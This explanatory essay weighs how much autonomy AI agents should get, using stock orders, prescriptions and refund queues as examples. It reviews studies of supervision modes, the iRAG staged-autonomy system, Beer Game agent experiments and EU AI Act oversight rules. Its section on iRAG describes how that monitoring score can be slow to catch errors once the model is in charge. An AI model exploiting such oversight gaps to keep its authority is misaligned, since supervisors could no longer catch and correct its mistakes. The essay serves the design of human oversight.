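An agent can more safely act before getting approval if someone can undo the action, but there is often a deadline for undoing it. If a shop's supplier accepts cancellations until Tuesday, the agent can order blazers on Monday and the manager has a day to cancel. After that, the shop has to take them. Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025), in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, reserve full automation for low-risk tasks whose errors are easy to reverse, and call for human approval of every output in the riskiest tasks.

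Even small, reversible errors add up if nobody notices them:

loss before discovery = decisions per day × share wrong × loss per error × days until discovery

Suppose an agent handles 2,000 refunds a day and has misread a rule, so it wrongly pays out $40 in 1 percent of cases. The company loses $800 a day, or $5,600 if it takes a week to notice. In the blazer shop, errors took longer to show. The agent had placed all three excessive orders before the first arrived, so guidance based on what was in the storeroom would have come too late.

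When an agent makes many decisions, the supervisor can check only some of them. At a minute each, checking a day's 2,000 refunds takes over 33 hours. If her time costs $60 an hour, the company would spend $2,000 a day to prevent at most $800 in losses, even if she never started approving refunds out of habit. Checking 50 refunds chosen at random costs $50 a day and gives her about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong refund on the first day, and a 97 percent chance within a week.

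Waiting for the supervisor can also be expensive. If a shop that sells 100 units a week runs out of stock for a day while an order waits for her consent, it loses about 14 sales, or $57 at a margin of $4 per unit. If a decision can't wait at all, she has to give her instructions in advance.

Whether guidance given in advance works depends on what the supervisor knows. She can state a lasting rule ahead of time, such as a limit on how much the storeroom holds, but she can't pass on news from a phone call she hasn't received yet. If news like that often changes the right decision, she needs a chance to speak at every step. Collaborative mode then has an advantage over advisory mode, because the agent can work out what the news implies and use it again next week. If she has seen only what the agent has seen, she has much less to add.

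How binding the manager's input should be depends on how accurate she is compared with the agent. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI tended to outperform it when they were better at the task on their own, and to do worse than it when they weren't. Revision also becomes riskier as the agent improves, and in the illustrative model it stopped being worthwhile once the agent was right about 88 percent of the time. But the relevant comparison is on the orders the manager wants to change, because an agent that is more accurate on most orders may still be less accurate on those few.

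Advisory mode makes most sense when the supervisor contributes judgment that she can't easily turn into facts for the agent, or when she wants a second opinion that won't drift towards her own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also recommends leaving the user in charge when she is trying to build her skills, or when the work is high-stakes and needs a lot of expertise.

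### Three cases

The entries in this table are assumptions for illustration:

| | Weekly stock order | Change to a blood-pressure drug | Refund queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | Until the supplier ships | The dose, but perhaps not the harm | Refusals yes, payments rarely |
| When do errors show? | After weeks | After days or weeks | When a customer complains, or never |
| How long can it wait? | A day | Usually a day or more | Minutes |
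| Decisions per supervisor | Up to 200 a week | 20 a day | 2,000 a day |
| Who has the missing facts? | Often the manager | Often the doctor or patient | Mostly the company's records |
| Who is more accurate? | About equal | Unclear | The agent, on routine cases |

For the stock order, collaborative mode looks best when the order is large, the product is new or a shipment is overdue. In those cases the manager is likely to know something useful, and the effects of a mistake would last for weeks. But working through 200 products at two minutes each would take her nearly seven hours every Monday, so the agent should place small, routine orders itself within limits she has set. The ordering experiment by Baek and colleagues supports frequent input but has no results for collaborative mode, so the choice between collaborative and advisory mode is based on reasoning rather than experimental results.

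When an agent advises on a prescription, the doctor should make the decision, and the agent should revise its proposal only when she gives it a fact. Suppose the agent proposes a larger dose because a patient's blood pressure is still high. If the doctor reports that the patient has been skipping his tablets, the agent should withdraw the proposal, because the dose may not be the problem. If she just thinks the increase is too aggressive, she should prescribe what she thinks best, and the agent should leave its assessment unchanged so that she has an independent opinion on record alongside her own.

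High stakes don't always rule out autonomous action. Automated insulin pumps use a glucose sensor to adjust doses every few minutes, because no doctor could approve each change. But these pumps follow narrow control rules with dose limits, and the sensor soon shows the effect of each dose. An open-ended agent that changes a patient's drugs doesn't have these limits or this feedback unless someone builds them in.

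The refund queue suits autonomous-with-guidance mode, with a cap on payments and a person deciding any refund above it. To find the agent's errors, the supervisor should check random samples of both approved and refused refunds rather than rely on complaints. Customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund but rarely when it pays one they didn't deserve, so if she relied on complaints alone, she would keep making the guidance more generous.

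The agent can also hand over the cases it is unsure about. Wulf and colleagues describe a virtual agent from the software company ServiceNow that transfers a conversation to a person when its confidence that it has understood the request falls below a threshold, typically around 60 percent. This saves a lot of time when most requests are routine, but it doesn't catch mistakes the agent makes with high confidence.

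### Moving between modes

A company can start with close supervision and relax it as evidence builds up. *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) describes iRAG, a system that automates this for customer-support questions.

At first, the system only observes. A person answers each question, and the system stores the question and answer as a past case. A language model also writes an answer, using up to five similar past cases, but nobody sees it. If those cases don't provide enough evidence, the model abstains. Otherwise, a separate call to the same model checks whether its answer covers the person's, and the result updates a score:

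score = weighted number of matches / weighted number of comparisons

With equal weights, the score is the share of answers that match. With fading weights, a comparison counts half as much after 500 newer ones. The score then moves the system between three stages:

| Stage | What happens | When the system enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent observer | The person decides and doesn't see the model's answer | At the start, or when the score falls below 0.55 |
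| Challenger | The person answers first, then sees the model's answer and past cases if the two disagree | Score above 0.70 after at least 30 comparisons |
| Main decision-maker | The model's answer is final unless it abstains or a person corrects it | Score above 0.80 |

A person can also give the model control or take it back, regardless of the score. The challenger stage is a form of advisory mode in which the person answers first, and the last stage is close to autonomous-with-guidance mode. iRAG has no collaborative stage because the model never revises its answer in response to an objection.

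Mazzoni and Failla tested the system on 2,000 invented support tickets spread over four quarters. In each quarter after the first, either 10 or 40 percent of the tickets closely repeated an earlier question whose right answer had changed. Simulated staff answered them: a chief executive who was always right, an expert who was reliable in one subject, and an intern who gave outdated answers. For comparison, the same model also ran without the stages and decided every ticket unless it abstained. These are the shares of final answers that were wrong:

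| | 10% changed | 40% changed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 11.5% | 17.2% |
| Model without stages | 5.5% | 14.0% |
| iRAG, old cases keep their weight | 5.5–5.8% | 9.5–10.4% |
| iRAG, old cases fade | 7.0–7.6% | 9.6–10.5% |

When few answers changed, the stages did not help. When many changed, the stages cut errors by about a third, and the model made the final decision on only 26 to 36 percent of tickets, compared with 60 percent without them. Letting old cases fade reduced errors on changed questions but added errors on the others, because the system also lost old answers that were still right. Notes with specific expiry conditions, like those suggested for the shop, might prevent some of that loss.

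The simulated staff made the task easier than it would be in practice. They accepted the model's challenge whenever it was right and rejected it otherwise, which real people don't do consistently. An infallible chief executive, which few companies have, also answered at least 800 of the 2,000 tickets in every arrangement, including all those in the first quarter. In later quarters, the chief executive also answered the hard tickets that needed a person's answer.

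The scheme's main weakness appears once the model is in charge, because people then answer few tickets and there is little to compare the model's answers with. The system records a new result only if a person marks an answer as wrong. If the score stood at 0.80 after 1,000 equally weighted comparisons, people would have to mark 455 errors before it fell below 0.55, or about 210 with fading weights. Because the system doesn't record answers that people check and find correct, the score also partly measures how hard people look for errors. Checking a random sample of answers and recording every result, right or wrong, would fix this.

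In the experiment, the system returned to the challenger stage every quarter, and the chief executive answered the next 100 tickets. Mazzoni and Failla say that regular review is necessary if the score is to justify continued autonomy. Abstention cannot replace this review. As main decision-maker, the model abstained on at most about 3 percent of tickets, yet between 23 and 34 percent of the changed questions received a wrong answer. The model probably treats outdated cases as good evidence. The system also stores the model's own answers as past cases, so one mistake can support the next.

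Another limit is that the score measures agreement with the staff, so a model that repeated the intern's mistakes could gain more authority. The model's authority also depends heavily on the thresholds. In the tests where 40 percent of answers changed, average final scores ranged only from 0.78 to 0.80, but the model ended up in charge in all ten runs under some settings and in none under another.

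A shop with one order a week would need 30 weeks of comparisons before the first challenge, and the weights would take almost ten years to fade by half. The scheme suits the refund queue much better. For the stock order, the manager could instead review the log at the end of each season and decide which products the agent may order alone.

The manager doesn't have to change the whole mode at once. Samani and Atkeson list six ways to adjust reliance on a language model: who does the job, how much weight to give the model's view, when to ask for it, whether to check it, how long to keep using it, and which options the model may choose from. For example, the manager could check only half the orders, or check them all but raise the agent's spending limit.

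A good record is weak evidence against rare disasters. If an agent makes 300 decisions without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, because an agent with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of making no serious errors in 300 decisions. Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend an independently verified mechanism that stops such errors, such as a hard limit on a dose. A second check by the same model may not be enough. When GPT-4 judged the block-moving plans itself, it accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

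### Levels, modes and archetypes

Feng and colleagues instead define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and execution with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver deals only with obstacles and important actions, and an observer can only watch or switch the agent off. The consultant level includes revision, since the agent redoes its plan after the user comments. Unlike in collaborative mode, though, the agent doesn't need the user's consent for every action.

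The six modes that Wulf and colleagues describe differ mainly in what prompts a human to take part. The human may do the whole job with AI assistance, approve every proposal, or carry out a fixed step in an otherwise automatic process. In the other three modes, the agent calls her when it is unsure, she steps in when she sees fit, or no human takes part. The distinction is useful for guidance mode, where a company has to decide whether reviews start when the agent asks, when the supervisor chooses, or on a schedule.

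*Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) sorts 113 papers on decisions made with language models into 17 archetypes, such as second opinion, counterargument and judge. Most archetypes describe the model's job more than who controls the action, so the same one can appear in several modes. In collaborative mode, the agent might argue against its own proposal before the manager responds. The paper cites a study by Chiang and colleagues in which groups made more accurate decisions when a model challenged an AI's recommendations, but challenging the majority's opinion did little to improve how groups used the AI.

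All three schemes are classifications, and none shows which arrangement produces better decisions. Wulf and colleagues drew their modes from public material about Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow products, and they call for studies that measure how well each mode performs. Their requirement of more than 95 percent accuracy for full automation is therefore a rule of thumb. Feng and colleagues present a conceptual argument. Chappidi and colleagues tested different archetypes as prompts on 100 radiology reports and concluded that the choice of archetype can change a model's answers, but no doctors used those answers to make decisions.

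*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) nevertheless adopts Feng's levels for rating the risks of a company's agents and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. Feng and colleagues also propose a test that could give the levels an empirical basis. It measures the least human involvement an agent needs to reach a required success rate. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone, then with approvals, then with feedback, until it reaches that rate. For the shop, each attempt would have to cover a whole season.

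### Cheaper on average, but less predictable

One argument for giving agents more autonomy is that involving people takes up their time and causes delays. People also make some decisions worse, as participants did when they edited correct plans in the experiment by He and colleagues. Feng and colleagues accept that full autonomy may be justified where human involvement demonstrably lowers quality.

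*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, from agents working with no supervisor. The agents played the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next one up the chain. Deliveries take about two weeks, only the retailer sees customer demand, and the team pays for leftover stock and late orders. With language models in all four roles, the best of several set-ups cut costs by as much as 80 percent compared with teams drawn from more than 100 students.

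But costs varied widely even though demand and instructions stayed the same. Each model played the 25-week game 30 times:

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The savings reported for GPT-5 mini and Qwen-3 4B imply that student teams spent between 5,900 and 6,900 on average. GPT-5 mini cost less than the students on average but much more in its worst run. Qwen's worst run still cost less than half the student average, so variation alone isn't a reason to bring people back. Student teams vary too, and a fair test of reliability would compare the spread of both. These models are older than the ones now in use.

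The variation grew over the weeks and along the supply chain from the retailer to the factory. A slightly different order in week 3 changes the stock and backlog that later decisions depend on, and each supplier then reacts to a different order. Long and colleagues call this growth in variation the agent bullwhip. It appeared even when customers bought exactly four units every week.

Choosing the most common of 10 or even 100 answers for each order didn't reduce the variation, which suggests that the models lacked a sound ordering rule and weren't just making random errors. Limiting each agent's budget prevented panic orders and cut average costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. Training on simulated games helped Qwen most of all.

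The experiment doesn't show whether a supervisor would have helped. She might stop an extreme order before it spread up the chain, but because she would see only one version of the season, she couldn't tell whether an unusual order came from the situation or from chance. The shop could run its agent ten times on the same Monday's data and show her the range of orders. If they ran from 20 to 140 units, she would know to look more closely.

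More autonomy doesn't always improve results, even on average. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) scored how independently agents worked in a simulated Beer Game and found that autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. Companies further up the supply chain did better with more autonomy, while those closer to the customer did worse. Long and colleagues found the most variation near the factory, so the companies that gain most on average may also face the widest range of outcomes.

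*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly against full autonomy, on the grounds that language models invent facts and misread ambiguous instructions, and that it is hard to assign responsibility when an agent causes harm. The paper doesn't test this argument against the alternatives. Its point about responsibility is also limited, because naming someone as responsible for 2,000 refunds a day doesn't give her control over them.

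### What European law requires

For some uses, the law limits the choice between these modes. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

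Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, so a high-risk system could work in any of the three modes. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border authorities' uses are exempt from this rule. A system at Feng's observer level would probably not meet Article 14, because its user can switch it off but can't reverse individual decisions.

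The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that orders blazers or refunds shoppers wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but one that adjusts a patient's treatment may well. Its developer would then have to show that the doctor can understand a proposed dose and reject it.
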